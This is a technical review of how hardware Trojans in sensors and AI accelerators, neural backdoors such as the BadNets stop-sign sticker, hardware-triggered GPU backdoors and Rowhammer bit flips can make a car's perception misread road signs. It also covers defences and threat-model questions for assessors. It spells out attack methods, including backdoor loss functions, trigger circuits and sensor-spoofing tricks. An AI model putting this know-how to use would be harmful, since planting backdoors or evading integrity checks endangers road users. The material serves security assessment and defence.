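# Hardware Trojans in the sensors and AI chips of perception systems: attackers, vehicle safety and defences

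## How a perception system works and where its hardware can be altered

A perception system is the part of an automated machine that turns sensor readings into a description of the machine's surroundings. In a self-driving car, it consists of cameras, radars, LiDARs (sensors that measure distance with laser light) and the computers that interpret their output. Neural networks do much of the interpreting, usually on an accelerator, a chip or part of a chip built to do their arithmetic quickly.

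The car relies on its sensors to report what is really there and on its accelerator to run the network that the car maker loaded, and it cannot easily check either. Both can fail because of ordinary faults or because of a hardware Trojan, a hidden malicious change to a chip, circuit board or sensor that stays inactive until a chosen condition occurs. Researchers have built Trojans for both sensors and accelerators in the laboratory. To judge the danger to a particular car, an assessor has to know which components a measurement passes through before the car acts on it, and which companies handled those components.

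### From a stop sign to the brakes

Suppose a car approaches a stop sign. The camera's lens focuses light from the sign onto a grid of tiny cells, each of which builds up electric charge in proportion to the light it receives. Each cell is a transducer, a component that turns a physical stimulus into an electrical signal. *SenTrojan* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a study of Trojans in sensors, describes three other components that most modern sensors share. An amplifier strengthens the transducer's weak signal, a filter reduces noise, and an analogue-to-digital converter measures the resulting voltage at regular intervals and outputs each measurement as a number.

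Later software cannot correct every fault in this analogue circuitry. A converter that samples 1,000 times a second records a 1,010-hertz oscillation as a 10-hertz one, and software cannot distinguish the two using the samples alone. The filter therefore has to remove the faster oscillation before the converter samples the signal.

A LiDAR emits laser pulses and times their echoes. The distance to an object is d = ct/2, where c is the speed of light and t is the round-trip time. An echo from a sign 30 metres away returns after about 200 nanoseconds, and a timing error of one nanosecond changes the measured distance by 15 centimetres. One pulse can produce several echoes, for instance when it clips the edge of the sign and travels on to a wall. LiDARs commonly keep the two strongest (Hallyburton and Pajic, 2026, *Anywhere, Any-Stymie*). A processor inside the LiDAR filters the echoes and assembles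 them into a point cloud, a set of 3D points, which it sends to the car's main computer. A similar processor turns the camera's raw cell values into an image. Both processors run firmware, which is software stored in the device's own memory.

The image then goes to the accelerator. A network's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers set during training, and an accelerator generally has too little memory to hold them all at once. *Evil from Within* (Warnecke, Speith and colleagues, 2023) describes how software on the car's computer usually streams weights and image data to the accelerator in portions, and the accelerator returns the results. The chip has no information about which network the weights belong to. If it changes a few weights as they arrive, it runs a different network, while the file in the car's storage remains intact.

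The network outputs the label "stop sign" with a score. Sensor fusion combines this output with the point cloud, the radar readings and perhaps a map. The planner, the software that chooses the car's path and speed, then sends a command to the brakes. Fusion gives some, but uneven, protection against a single bad sensor. Hallyburton and Pajic point out that LiDAR data often determine where the system places obstacles, even in a car with working cameras. The system depends on the cameras, however, to tell what a sign means. The point cloud shows only a flat object on a pole, so unless the map lists a stop sign there, the car has little other data that could reveal a mistake by the camera network.

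The brakes are among the best protected parts of the car. Their controllers fall under functional-safety standards such as ISO 26262 and sit behind authenticated networks, whereas sensors receive far less scrutiny, according to Hallyburton and Pajic. These protections do not help when the planner issues a genuine command based on false data.

### From a circuit design to the road

A chip begins as code that describes what the circuit should do. Software turns the code into a netlist, a list of logic gates and their connections, and then into a layout, a drawing of every transistor and wire. A factory called a foundry makes the chip from the layout. What a dishonest participant can do depends largely on which of these forms it handles.

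Few firms design a whole chip alone; most buy reusable circuit designs, known as IP cores, from specialised vendors. A vendor knows its own core in full and can hide a Trojan in it, but usually knows little about the rest of the chip. This matters less if the core is the accelerator itself, one of the cases that Warnecke and colleagues consider.

The design house, which combines the blocks, has access to the whole design. A malicious insider there can change circuit parameters or the choice of components. Wang and colleagues note that comparing the product with a golden reference, a chip or design known to be untampered, fails as a check when the same party controls both. An outside integrator has less access. *CITADEL* (2026), a system that generates Trojans for testing defences, assumes an integrator who can edit the code but has no access to the layout, and who must therefore build the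 Trojan from signals already in the code.

Even an honest design house relies on software written by others, which *Can SOLARBURST go silicon?* (Hashmat, Li and Torres-Arias, 2026) examines step by step. A compromised synthesis tool, which turns code into a netlist, can add hidden logic. A compromised verification tool can approve a netlist that no longer matches the code. A compromised tool for adding test circuitry can leave an undocumented test port. Because these tools read the design files, including blocks from other vendors, an attacker can use a compromised tool to steal designs as well as alter them. The attacker need not work for the toolmaker, and could instead compromise one of the many open-source libraries that chip-design software includes. Hashmat and colleagues identify 717 possible attacks, counted as combinations of entry point, design step and outcome, and rate 60 as highly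 feasible. They carried out three attacks, on open-source tools.

Synthesis also uses a library of standard cells, which are ready-made designs for individual gates. *An Automated Framework for Generating Stealthy Cell-Embedded Hardware Trojans* (2026) considers a library supplier who changes the inside of a cell but preserves its normal function and listed characteristics. The design house then unknowingly inserts the Trojan wherever its tools select that cell.

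Most design houses own no advanced factory, so they send the layout to an outside foundry. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026) names three parties who could insert, replace or alter cells at this point: the foundry, a rogue process engineer, and someone who intercepts the file in transit. The foundry can see the position of every transistor, but it usually cannot know which network an accelerator will run, because the trained network often does not exist yet. In analogue circuits, a subtle change also has to work despite slight manufacturing variations from chip to chip. The design house can compare the finished chip with the layout it sent.

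A packaging firm then encloses the bare chip and adds electrical contacts. It does not need the design files for this work, so its main opportunity for tampering is to substitute another chip. The board assembler sees the components and the tracks between them, and can swap a component, add a small circuit or reroute a track. Board area and the enclosure limit what will fit, but the assembler is still well placed to tamper with many sensors, because their amplifiers and filters are separate parts on the board.

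The vehicle maker selects suppliers, loads the networks and decides how much weight fusion gives to each sensor. It can observe a sensor's output but much less of its internal workings. LiDAR firmware is proprietary and often written by third-party vendors, and Hallyburton and Pajic report that the firm that builds the sensor into a vehicle rarely inspects this firmware. A workshop handles one car at a time but has direct access to its parts. It can replace a sensor or rewrite a sensor's calibration settings, which the digital signature on the main firmware typically does not cover.

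Official assessments suggest that a hardware Trojan is possible at every step of production but likelier at some. NIST's *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025), from the US standards institute, finds the risk more common in the early stages of design and manufacturing. The German microelectronics institute IHP studied distributed production for BSI, the federal office for information security, and concluded that every step offers a way to impair safety or function, as idw's *Threat from Hardware Trojans* (2024) reports. The early stages seem the right place to look first for an accelerator, but assembly and repair probably deserve as much attention for a sensor with separate components on its board.

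### Triggers, payloads and neural backdoors

A Trojan's trigger is the condition that activates it, and its payload is what it does once active. If someone puts a yellow sticker on the stop sign, one small circuit in an altered accelerator could detect the unusually large numbers that the sticker produces inside the network, and another could then raise the score for "speed limit" above the score for "stop sign". *HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack of this kind, which also changes the network slightly so that the trigger circuit has a clear signal to detect.

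A Trojan's payload does the harm, and its trigger keeps the Trojan hidden until then. A good trigger is a condition that ordinary use and testing almost never produce. Wang and colleagues give the example of one random 1,024-bit input, which a tester feeding in random values has a 1 in 2¹⁰²⁴ chance of hitting on each try. If an attacker triggers the Trojan through a sensor's analogue circuits, the trigger is instead a physical signal, which the Trojan must detect amid noise without disturbing normal readings.

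A neural backdoor, which is behaviour hidden in a neural network that appears only when its trigger is present, can produce the same misreading on untampered hardware. *BadNets* (2017) demonstrated one using 8,612 images of US traffic signs. The researchers pasted a yellow square about the size of a sticky note onto stop signs in some of the training images, relabelled those signs as speed limits and trained a sign detector on the result.

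Two measures describe how well such an attack works. Let x be an ordinary image with correct label y, and let f(x) be the label that the network assigns. Amgain and colleagues write the triggered image as

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·δ,

where δ is the sticker and m marks the pixels that it covers. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary images for which f(x) = y. Attack success rate is the share of triggered images for which f(x′) is the label the attacker wants. In *BadNets* the untampered detector had a clean accuracy of 90.0 per cent and the backdoored one 89.3 per cent, while the attack success rate was 90.3 per cent.

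A buyer who looked only at average clean accuracy would see a loss of 0.7 percentage points and probably accept the network. But accuracy on genuine speed-limit signs fell from 88.3 to 82.9 per cent, and a gain on warning signs made up much of the difference. A buyer who saw the results for each class might have asked questions, though those results would not have revealed a backdoor. The success rate also calls for caution, because it was measured on images with a digitally added square. The physical trial was a photograph of one real stop sign with a yellow note on it, and the network labelled the sign a speed limit with 95 per cent confidence.

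Later work has made triggers more selective. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a US intelligence research programme, describe triggers that work only on one class of object, in one position or in one colour, and others that tint the whole image. In a network that locates objects, a trigger can delete an object from the output. They also warn that errors do not prove tampering. A network that misreads stop signs may simply have learned badly, and an adversarial example, an input crafted to fool an untampered network, can have much the same effect as a trigger.

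Both measures also apply to altered accelerators, provided the tester runs the network on the chip in question. In the attack that Amgain and colleagues designed, the network mislabels triggered images only when it runs on the altered hardware.

### Circuits, firmware, signals and weights

The stop sign can become a speed limit, or disappear, through four kinds of interference that are easy to confuse.

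| Interference | What the attacker changes | What remains as supplied | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered circuits | Transistors, components or wiring in a chip, board or sensor | Firmware and weights | Replacing the part |
| Altered firmware | Code or settings in the device's memory | Circuits and weights | Loading clean firmware |
| Signal injection | Nothing inside the car; light, sound or radio waves reach a sensor from outside | Circuits, firmware and weights | Usually, the end of the signal |
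| Altered weights | The numbers that make up the trained network | Circuits and firmware | Replacing the network |

Signal injection works on untampered sensors because every sensor responds to more than its designer intended. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, distinguish signals of the right kind but outside the intended range, such as ultrasound in a microphone made for audible sound, from signals of the wrong kind. Laser light, for example, can make some microphones register a voice. Sound at the right pitch can vibrate the tiny mechanical structure in an accelerometer, making the sensor report movement.

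Real attacks combine these categories, so inspecting one layer can miss the fault. Hallyburton and Pajic altered a LiDAR's firmware to generate false points when it received a key sent by modulated light. Wang and colleagues built altered circuits, some of which make a sensor susceptible to an injected signal that the original would have resisted. Warnecke and colleagues designed a circuit that replaces weights as they stream into the accelerator, so a cryptographic check of the stored network does not detect the change.

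Published sources use these terms differently. Reese and colleagues define a trojan as a backdoor in a neural network. *A Survey of Trojan Attacks and Defenses to Deep Neural Networks* (Jin, Wen and colleagues, 2024) uses "Trojan" and "backdoor" as names for the same attack and lists hardware-based Trojans as one of five kinds of neural-network Trojan. NIST's glossary of attacks on machine learning (2025) defines a trojan as a malicious modification to a model, but also allows the word to mean "backdoor pattern", which it defines as a change to the input, such as the sticker in the stop-sign case.

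From here on, "hardware Trojan" means altered circuits, "firmware malware" means malicious code in a device's memory, and "neural backdoor" means hidden behaviour in a network, however it got there. Warnecke and colleagues designed a hardware Trojan whose payload is a neural backdoor. The Trojan's trigger is the target network streaming into the chip, and the backdoor's trigger is the marked stop sign coming into view.

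## Deciding who the attacker is: model owners, suppliers and outsiders

In the attack that Warnecke and colleagues designed, a chip company could alter the accelerator, a mechanic could load the false weights into it years later, and a third person could put the marker on the stop sign. The three have different access and knowledge, so a check that stops one of them may not stop the other two. An assessor therefore begins with a threat model, a written statement of who the attacker is, what they can change, what they know and when they can reach the system.

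Most published attacks assume that someone has corrupted either the network or the hardware, but not both. The defences suited to each assumption overlap less than one might hope.

### Six kinds of attacker

| Attacker | What they can alter | What they know of the model | When they need access | Checks that still have some value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious model owner | The weights and the structure of the network | Everything | Before delivery, or at any update | Searching the network for backdoors; training it a little further; comparing its results on different chips |
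| Supplier with access to chip and model | Circuits and some weights | Everything, or enough to choose useful signals inside the network | During chip design, and again before the network ships | Inspecting the circuit; comparing the chip's results with those of an independent chip |
| Chip maker who never sees the model | Circuits | Nothing at the time of manufacture | During design or manufacture; for a targeted attack, someone must reach the chip again later | Inspecting the circuit; comparing results with an independent chip; guarding every route for reprogramming |
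| Workshop or transit tamperer | Parts, firmware, calibration settings, stored weights | Whatever they can copy from the vehicle | A period alone with the part or the car | Comparing the part with an untampered one; signatures on firmware and weights; attestation, a device's cryptographic proof of which code it is running |
| Attacker who disturbs untampered hardware | Bits in memory while the system runs | From the network's layout alone to every weight, depending on the aim | During operation, usually through a program on the same computer | Error-correcting memory; repeated checks of the weights in memory; keeping other people's programs off the computer |
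| Sender of a trigger | Only what reaches the sensors | Nothing beyond the trigger | A moment within range of the sensors | Finding the implant beforehand; comparing several sensors |

The value of a check often depends on when the tampering happened. If a workshop swaps one car's camera for a tampered one, the car maker can compare it with thousands of untampered cameras. If the designer of an accelerator put the Trojan in, every copy contains it, so there is no untampered copy to serve as a "golden reference". Formal verification, a mathematical proof that a circuit meets its specification, has a similar problem, because the dishonest designer would be performing it. Warnecke and colleagues conclude that the only workable option in that case is to reverse-engineer the circuit and look for malicious functions, which is itself hard.

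### Inside one company, outside another

The terms "insider" and "outsider" mean little unless the organisation is named. A rogue engineer at a foundry is an insider there and can see the chip's layout, but she is an outsider to the firm that trains the network and has never seen its weights. A data scientist at that firm can change the network but not the chip's circuits. A mechanic at an authorised workshop is an insider in the car maker's service organisation, but an outsider to both the foundry and the training firm.

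From here on, "outside attacker" means someone with no legitimate control of the model, whether they alter hardware, disturb it while it runs or send a trigger from a distance. The foundry engineer is therefore an outside attacker, even though she has a pass. A "supplier attacker" is a hardware supplier who misuses legitimate access, and both terms can apply to the same company. Whether the supplier also handles the network matters more than the label. A chip company that helps its customer convert a trained network to run on the accelerator has seen both the chip and the network. The attack by Amgain and colleagues, which changes the two together, needs an attacker in roughly that position.

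A chip maker who never sees the network is at a disadvantage, but not permanently, because once the car is on sale anyone can buy one and try to extract the weights. Warnecke and colleagues assume the attacker does this, and their attacker needs only a copy of the finished network, not its training data. A car maker that relies on the foundry not knowing the network may therefore lose that protection soon after launch.

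### Different people can implant, arm and trigger

A hardware Trojan built before the neural network exists has to receive its instructions later. Warnecke and colleagues say this could happen during a routine inspection or a break-in, over a remote connection, or by infiltrating the company that deploys the network. They add that one party can alter the hardware and another can construct the backdoor without either knowing the details of the other's work.

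This division lets an attacker put a dormant Trojan into every car of a model line and arm it only in a chosen few. Driving tests on a new car would not reveal the Trojan, because the circuit has no false weights to insert yet. Tests on a random sample of cars already on the road would probably miss the armed ones. The assessor can still examine the circuit itself or test the car again after anyone has had access to it, but both options are less convenient.

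The person who sends the trigger needs less than anyone else involved in the attack. The LiDAR implant that Hallyburton and Pajic built responds to a key in modulated light, so anyone who has the key can use it. A sticker on a stop sign can act as a trigger without a key, and someone could put it up without knowing what it does. Catching that person might not help investigators identify the company that altered the chip.

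It also complicates estimates of how capable the attacker must be. Warnecke and colleagues place their attack within reach of nation-states and multinational corporations. That seems fair for implanting and arming the Trojan, but anyone with a sticker could carry out the last step.

### A dishonest model owner and untampered chips

Even if every chip in the car is exactly as its designer intended, a model owner can still make a neural network give one answer on one chip and a different answer on another. *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (Möller, Imgrund and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most large neural networks.

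Their attacker may be the firm that supplies the network, someone who tampers with it on the way to the customer, or someone who uploads a doctored copy to a public library of models. The attacker knows that the victim develops on one type of GPU and runs the finished product on another, and wants the network to misclassify a chosen input only on the second type. Anyone who investigates the failure on a development machine then gets the correct answer.

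#### Why two correct chips can disagree

Computers store most numbers to a limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. On a calculator that keeps three significant digits, adding 0.004 to 1.00 gives 1.00, because the calculator rounds the 4 away, and adding another 0.004 changes nothing. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and adding that to 1.00 gives 1.01. In general, (a + b) + c need not equal a + (b + c).

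A GPU adds up thousands of products at a time, and different GPUs group them differently, so two chips without faults can return slightly different sums. Möller and colleagues illustrate this with a table of 100 by 100 numbers, each equal to 0.01. Squaring every number and adding the squares should give exactly 10,000 × 0.0001 = 1. An Nvidia A100 returned 0.99999994 and an Nvidia H100 returned 0.99999905, which are one step and sixteen steps below 1, counting in the smallest steps the 32-bit number format allows there.

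A trained network is therefore not quite one function. Write fᵢ(x; h) for the score that it gives to class i when it processes input x on hardware h. Its label is the class with the highest score:

F(x; h) = arg maxᵢ fᵢ(x; h).

The winning class normally leads by far more than a few millionths, so rounding does not change the label. The attacker wants a target input x̂ for which F(x̂; h₁) ≠ F(x̂; h₂), with everything else unchanged.

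#### The two steps

First, the attacker trains the network a little further, on one GPU, until the two highest scores for the target almost tie. The training minimises

L = α·L_diff + β·L_class + γ·L_reg.

L_diff is the gap between the two highest scores, and it produces the tie. L_class is the amount, if any, by which a wrong class outscores the right one, and it keeps the correct label narrowly in front. L_reg is the squared distance between the new and original weights, and it confines the change to the neighbourhood of the target. The constants α, β and γ set the relative importance of the three terms.

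The second step makes the two GPUs round to opposite sides of the tie. Ordinary training cannot do this, because rounding errors change in jumps as the weights change, leaving no useful gradient to follow. The attack instead generates a few hundred variants of the network and keeps any on which the GPUs disagree. Some variants reorder the internal weights, which leaves the exact mathematics unchanged but alters the order of the additions. Others flip a few bits in the weights. The attack alternates between the two steps for at most six rounds.

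Much of the success comes from the first step, which on its own succeeded in 56 per cent of attempts on one of the networks, compared with 96 per cent when both kinds of variant were added.

#### What the experiments found

Möller and colleagues used five GPU set-ups: an H100, an A100, an A100 divided into virtual partitions, an A40 and a Quadro RTX 6000. They tested three public image classifiers, ResNet-18, EfficientNetV2-S and a Vision Transformer (ViT). For every pair of GPUs they made 100 attempts, each with a target drawn at random from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They then tried a harder version, in which the network had to be wrong on one GPU and right on all the others.

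| Network | Success on a pair of GPUs (32-bit numbers, average for each GPU) | Success when exactly one GPU must err | Backdoors left after one step of further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 94–98% | 64–93% | 5.98% |
| ResNet-18 | 100%, except between the two A100 set-ups | 90–99% | 0.34% |
| EfficientNetV2-S | 100% | 94–99% | 0.00% |

The altered networks kept a median of 99.8 per cent of their original performance, so a buyer who measured accuracy on clean inputs would have no reason to reject them.

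The attack depends on small differences in calculation between set-ups, as the exception in the table shows. With ResNet-18, the plain A100 and the partitioned A100 produced results identical down to the last bit, so the attacker had nothing to exploit. The 75 per cent average for each of these two set-ups is consistent with 100 per cent success with three partners and zero with the fourth. With the other two networks, partitioning the same chip changed the calculation enough for the attack to work almost every time. An assessor therefore cannot assume that chips with the same part number will behave identically. Even for ResNet-18 the match may not have been perfect, since the averages published for two 16-bit number formats imply two or three successes in 100 attempts on that pair.

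The attack succeeded more than half the time with up to four target photographs in one network, but was ineffective with five. Each photograph needs its own near-tie, and the adjustments start to conflict as photographs are added.

There is no obvious place in the network to look for the damage, either. The researchers copied intermediate results from one GPU to another, layer by layer, to find where the results diverged. In ViT, most of the difference came from the first layer, while in the other two networks small differences built up from layer to layer. When they restricted all changes in ViT to that layer, success fell only from 96 to 95 per cent, including on pairs of GPUs that compute the layer identically.

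#### Four defences

One defence adds random noise to every input. The backdoors survived noise of up to about a thousand of the smallest numerical steps, but soon failed above that level. Processing several images at once, which also changes the order of additions, had effects that varied with the network and the GPUs. The backdoors' success rate stayed near 100 per cent, dropped to about 50 or 20 per cent, or collapsed. Running the network at lower precision left about 25 per cent of the backdoors working in ViT, 20 per cent in EfficientNetV2-S and 10 per cent in ResNet-18.

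Further training on clean images worked best. One step removed nearly all the backdoors, and after three steps fewer than one in a hundred remained in any of the networks. Möller and colleagues recommend this defence, and their results support it, but they count a backdoor as removed once the two GPUs agree on the label, even if the label is wrong. A target on the boundary between two classes could therefore be misclassified on both chips and its backdoor still be counted as removed.

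The noise result matters most for a car. For a pixel value near 1, a thousand of the smallest steps come to about 0.00006, whereas one brightness level in an 8-bit image is about 0.004. Two successive frames of the same stop sign from the same camera will almost certainly differ by more than the backdoor tolerates. The attack as published therefore suits someone who can submit an exact image file. It is a poor way to make a car misread a road sign unless the attacker also controls the camera's digital output. A model owner who wanted to cause crashes would do better with an ordinary neural backdoor triggered by a sticker.

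Car makers typically evaluate a network on large GPUs in a data centre and then install it on a different chip in the vehicle. The experiments undermine the assumption that good results on the GPUs will carry over to the vehicle's chip. None of the five set-ups was a vehicle computer, and all came from Nvidia. Möller and colleagues expect results to differ more between chips from different makers, because their software differs as well.

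### Disturbing the memory of a running system

An attacker who supplied neither the chip nor the network can still change the weights while the car's computer is using them. The best-studied method is Rowhammer. Main memory stores each bit as an electric charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. If a program reads one row rapidly and repeatedly, cells in neighbouring rows leak charge, and a bit can flip before the memory next refreshes it.

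Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, were the first to do this on a separate graphics card. On an Nvidia RTX A6000, they obtained eight bit flips in the four sections of memory they attacked. A single flip could ruin a network if it hit the highest exponent bit of a 16-bit weight. This typically multiplies the weight by 65,536, so 0.01 becomes about 655. One such flip cut the accuracy of ResNet-50, an image classifier, from 80.26 per cent to 0.08 per cent. Flips in the less significant digits had practically no effect. The attacker needed a program on the same GPU as the victim, with the two sets of data side by side in memory and error correction switched off. The researchers found no flips on an A100 or an RTX 3080.

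Warnecke and colleagues set Rowhammer aside in 2023, arguing that it requires access to the memory, is unreliable and may take days to flip a single bit. The objection about access still holds, but the one about reliability is now much weaker. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) produced between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four Nvidia workstation GPUs, compared with about 16 in the 2025 attack.

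At that density, error correction begins to fail. The usual code repairs one flipped bit in a small block of data and detects two, but three can go undetected. On an A6000 with error correction on, the researchers took full control of the host computer after about four days of preparation and less than two minutes of attack. In its August 2026 guidance, which OSG (2026), a research-computing network, passed on to its members, Nvidia still recommends error correction but warns against treating it as a complete defence. It also advises operators to isolate the host's memory from the GPU. The attack produced no flips on the newer GDDR6 cards tested, or on those with HBM or GDDR6X memory.

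#### Wrecking a network is easier than steering it

An attacker who only wants the network to fail does not need to know much about it. Compact networks store most weights as 8-bit integers but keep a few sensitive numbers at higher precision. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that flipping one random bit among those numbers in ResNet-18 cut accuracy by a median of 75 percentage points, while a flip among the ordinary weights typically did not reduce accuracy. The attacker must know the network's layout but none of its weights or data. On a real server, the attack brought the median accuracy of all ten networks tested to within 2.2 per cent of random guessing. The attacking program had no special privileges but had to run on the same machine.

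Planting a quiet backdoor by flipping bits in memory is harder. Li, Meng and colleagues (2025) found in *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* that one flipped bit can be enough in a network with full-precision weights. But that bit has to be stored in a vulnerable memory cell. *ROBBIN* (2026) reports that 0.05 per cent of cells are vulnerable and that their positions differ between memory devices. Unwanted flips nearby can also wreck the network and reveal the attack. An assessor can reasonably expect this kind of attacker to cause sudden failure more often than a selective misreading of stop signs.

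Flipping carefully chosen bits endangers a moving car far more than flipping random ones. In *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) flipped pairs of bits in the network of openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, during simulated drives. Random pairs almost never mattered. Pairs they selected with full knowledge of the weights, and flipped at a dangerous moment, produced a lane-departure hazard in 76 per cent of runs. The researchers inserted the faults directly, so the experiment shows the consequences of such an attack but not how anyone would carry it out in a car.

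Repeatedly checking the weights in memory would expose many of these attacks, but not all. In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) used bit flips to gain control of the tables that determine which program may use which part of GPU memory, and could then read and write all of that memory. They changed a single branch instruction in Nvidia's library of mathematical routines, and the accuracy of networks using it fell from as much as 80 per cent to zero. A checksum of the weights would have missed this because the weights did not change. This attack, too, needed error correction to be off.

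The GPU attacks described above all require the attacker to run a program on the victim's machine. In a data centre, renting time on a shared GPU may be enough. In a car, the attacker must first install an app or break into the computer some other way. If the perception computer runs only software signed by the car maker, the attacker needs to find another weakness before using these attacks. Signed software does not rule out Rowhammer, however. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar cite ThrowHammer, an earlier attack that reached ordinary computer memory over a network, so the computer's network connections need checking too. None of these experiments attacked the memory of a vehicle computer, so an assessor has to establish which memory the car uses and whether anyone has tested it.

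### What each assumption leaves open

If the defender assumes that the hardware is sound, the natural checks are a checksum and a scan of the network. A checksum is a short number computed from the weights that changes if they do, so it exposes any change made after the owner approved the file. The scan looks for signs of a backdoor, such as an unusually easy route from one class to another, and has some chance of exposing one that the owner put there. Neither check works against the chip that Warnecke and colleagues altered, because the chip replaces weights after both checks are over.

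If the model owner is dishonest instead, even a thorough inspection of the accelerator will not protect the car maker, because a fault-free chip runs the owner's network exactly as written, including any backdoor. A checksum doesn't help either, since it only confirms that the car holds the file the owner sent. In the attack by Möller and colleagues, the chip's normal rounding acts as the trigger, so inspecting the chip would reveal no fault.

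Running the same images through the car's accelerator and an independent chip can detect some attacks in both cases. The comparison reveals an altered chip if the test images include the trigger, and a hardware-triggered backdoor if they include the target. It misses an ordinary neural backdoor because both chips return the same wrong label. The chips can also disagree without any attack when the network scores two labels almost equally.

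The size of the disagreement helps to distinguish rounding from replaced weights. Rounding shifts the scores by tiny amounts, whereas replaced weights should usually shift them by much more, probably even on images without a sticker. An assessor therefore learns more from the same test by comparing the full scores rather than just the labels. A supplier who controls both the chip and the network could still defeat the test by designing them together so that scores differ only when the trigger appears.

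### Questions for choosing a threat model

An assessor can usually settle which rows of the table apply by putting a few questions to the car maker.

- **Who trained the network, and who can change it later?** If the answer is an outside firm, that firm belongs in the threat model, along with anyone who can publish an update. The car maker should ask for the right to scan the network and train it further. It would then have to repeat its safety tests, because further training changes the network that passed them.
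- **Does any supplier handle both the chip and the network?** This includes a chip company that only converts the network for its hardware. If so, separate inspections of chip and network are not enough.
- **Who can write to the accelerator or the sensors after they leave the factory?** Every such route, from a workshop tool to a remote update, is a way to arm a dormant Trojan.
- **On which hardware did the car maker test the network?** Results from a data-centre GPU do not carry over automatically to the chip in the car.
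- **Whose programs run on the perception computer?** If other companies' software shares its memory, bit-flip attacks become relevant, and the type of memory and its error correction need checking.
- **Is the likely target one car or the whole fleet?** Someone after a particular passenger may find a workshop the cheapest way in. Someone after a fleet needs a position in design, manufacture or software supply.

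For an ordinary car maker that buys its network from another firm, the model owner is probably the first attacker to consider. The owner can alter the weights without access to a chip factory, and one update can reach every car. If the car maker trains its own network and guards it well, suppliers come first, because the parts it did not make are then the most exposed.

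## Tampering in the analogue circuits of sensors and in cameras

A supplier who tampers with a sensor can falsify a measurement before the sensor converts it to a number. Suppose a temperature sensor represents 20 °C as 0.20 volts, and a hidden circuit lowers the voltage to 0.10. The converter measures the 0.10 volts correctly, and the sensor reports 10 °C. A checksum or digital signature would not reveal the error, because it only shows that the number reached the car's computer intact. Software can catch the error only by comparing the reading with something else, such as a second sensor or a limit on how quickly temperature can change.

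Earlier research on Trojans mostly did not examine the analogue circuits of sensors. A2, an analogue Trojan in a processor, builds up charge in a capacitor, but a program running on the chip must trigger it. *Integrated Sensor* used the temperature sensor built into a programmable chip to trigger a Trojan in the same chip. *SenTrojan* instead uses an external physical signal to make a sensor produce false output.

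A Trojan is hard to build into an analogue circuit. The exact voltage is the measurement, so anything connected to the wire draws a little current and shifts the reading, and too large a shift would fail calibration. A digital wire carries only a 0 or a 1, and a few extra gates that read it rarely change its value. Noise in the analogue circuit also makes it hard to choose a threshold for the trigger. Ordinary light or sound may activate the Trojan if the threshold is low, while a high threshold requires a strong or nearby trigger signal.

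Wang and colleagues also bar their attacker from using processors and microcontrollers, which are uncommon in this part of a sensor and need supporting circuits that an inspector might notice. The attacker may use only simple logic gates, switches, resistors, capacitors and diodes.

### Added circuits that recognise a signal

In Wang and colleagues' "logic-rule-driven" design, a small added circuit monitors the sensor's voltage while drawing almost no current. It detects a feature that normal use seldom produces, such as a voltage within a set range or an unusually fast oscillation. The circuit can also require several features at once or in a fixed order, although the published results list only one feature per sensor.

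A capacitor charges while the feature is present. If the signal lasts a few seconds, the charge reaches a threshold and the Trojan activates. If the signal stops early, the charge leaks away, so a brief factory test would probably miss the Trojan even if it happened to use the right signal. Once the Trojan is active, a latch (a circuit that holds its state) can keep it active after the signal ends.

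Some sensors cannot pick up a suitable signal from a distance, so the attacker adds a second transducer. The researchers put a light detector in temperature sensors and a microphone in infrared and pressure sensors. They left the timing circuit out of these versions, reasoning that manufacturers seldom test a sensor with signals it is not meant to measure. The recognition circuits used 11 or 15 small components.

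### Ordinary components that produce a false reading

In the other design, called physical-effect-driven, the attacker chooses or adjusts ordinary components so that a signal outside the sensor's intended range produces a false reading. The design has no circuit for detecting a trigger.

An attacker can exploit the way an amplifier clips any signal that would exceed its maximum or minimum output voltage. If the amplifier clips the peaks and troughs of a rapid oscillation equally, the average stays the same, and the filter that follows removes the oscillation. If the attacker lowers only the upper limit, the amplifier cuts off more of the peaks than of the troughs, which lowers the average. For example, a sine wave between −1 and +1 averages zero, but cutting off everything above +0.5 lowers the average to about −0.11. The filter passes this average on as if it were a genuine, slowly changing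 measurement. Ordinary readings stay below the lowered limit and come through unchanged.

Another way is to choose a component whose output is not quite proportional to its input. If the input voltage is V, the output is approximately A₁V + A₂V², where A₁ is the intended gain and A₂ would be zero in a perfect component. For an oscillation V = a cos ωt, the squared term becomes

A₂V² = ½A₂a² + ½A₂a² cos 2ωt.

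The filter removes everything that oscillates rapidly, but the constant term ½A₂a² remains. The attacker can vary the false reading by slowly varying the signal's strength a. Components made for the same purpose can differ considerably in A₂, so the attacker may only need to select an unusually poor one.

These changes added one component or none. In one temperature sensor, the only change was a longer wire, which picked up radio waves more strongly. An investigator who found it would struggle to prove sabotage, because honest designs have similar faults. Xiao and colleagues' catalogue of unintended weaknesses includes clipping, disproportionate response and wires that act as antennas. It is easier for an assessor to determine whether a sensor responds to such signals than whether someone intended it to.

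### Fixed readings, controlled readings and burnt-out sensors

Wang and colleagues distinguish three effects. Static spoofing makes the sensor report one fixed false value, which can persist until someone resets or replaces the sensor. Dynamic spoofing lets the attacker vary the false reading over time, so it can change in a plausible way. Permanent denial of service stops the sensor from providing valid measurements.

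The recognition circuits mainly produced fixed values or loss of service, because controlling a reading continuously requires an extra transducer. The physical-effect designs mainly produced readings the attacker controlled, which generally last only while the attacker keeps sending the signal.

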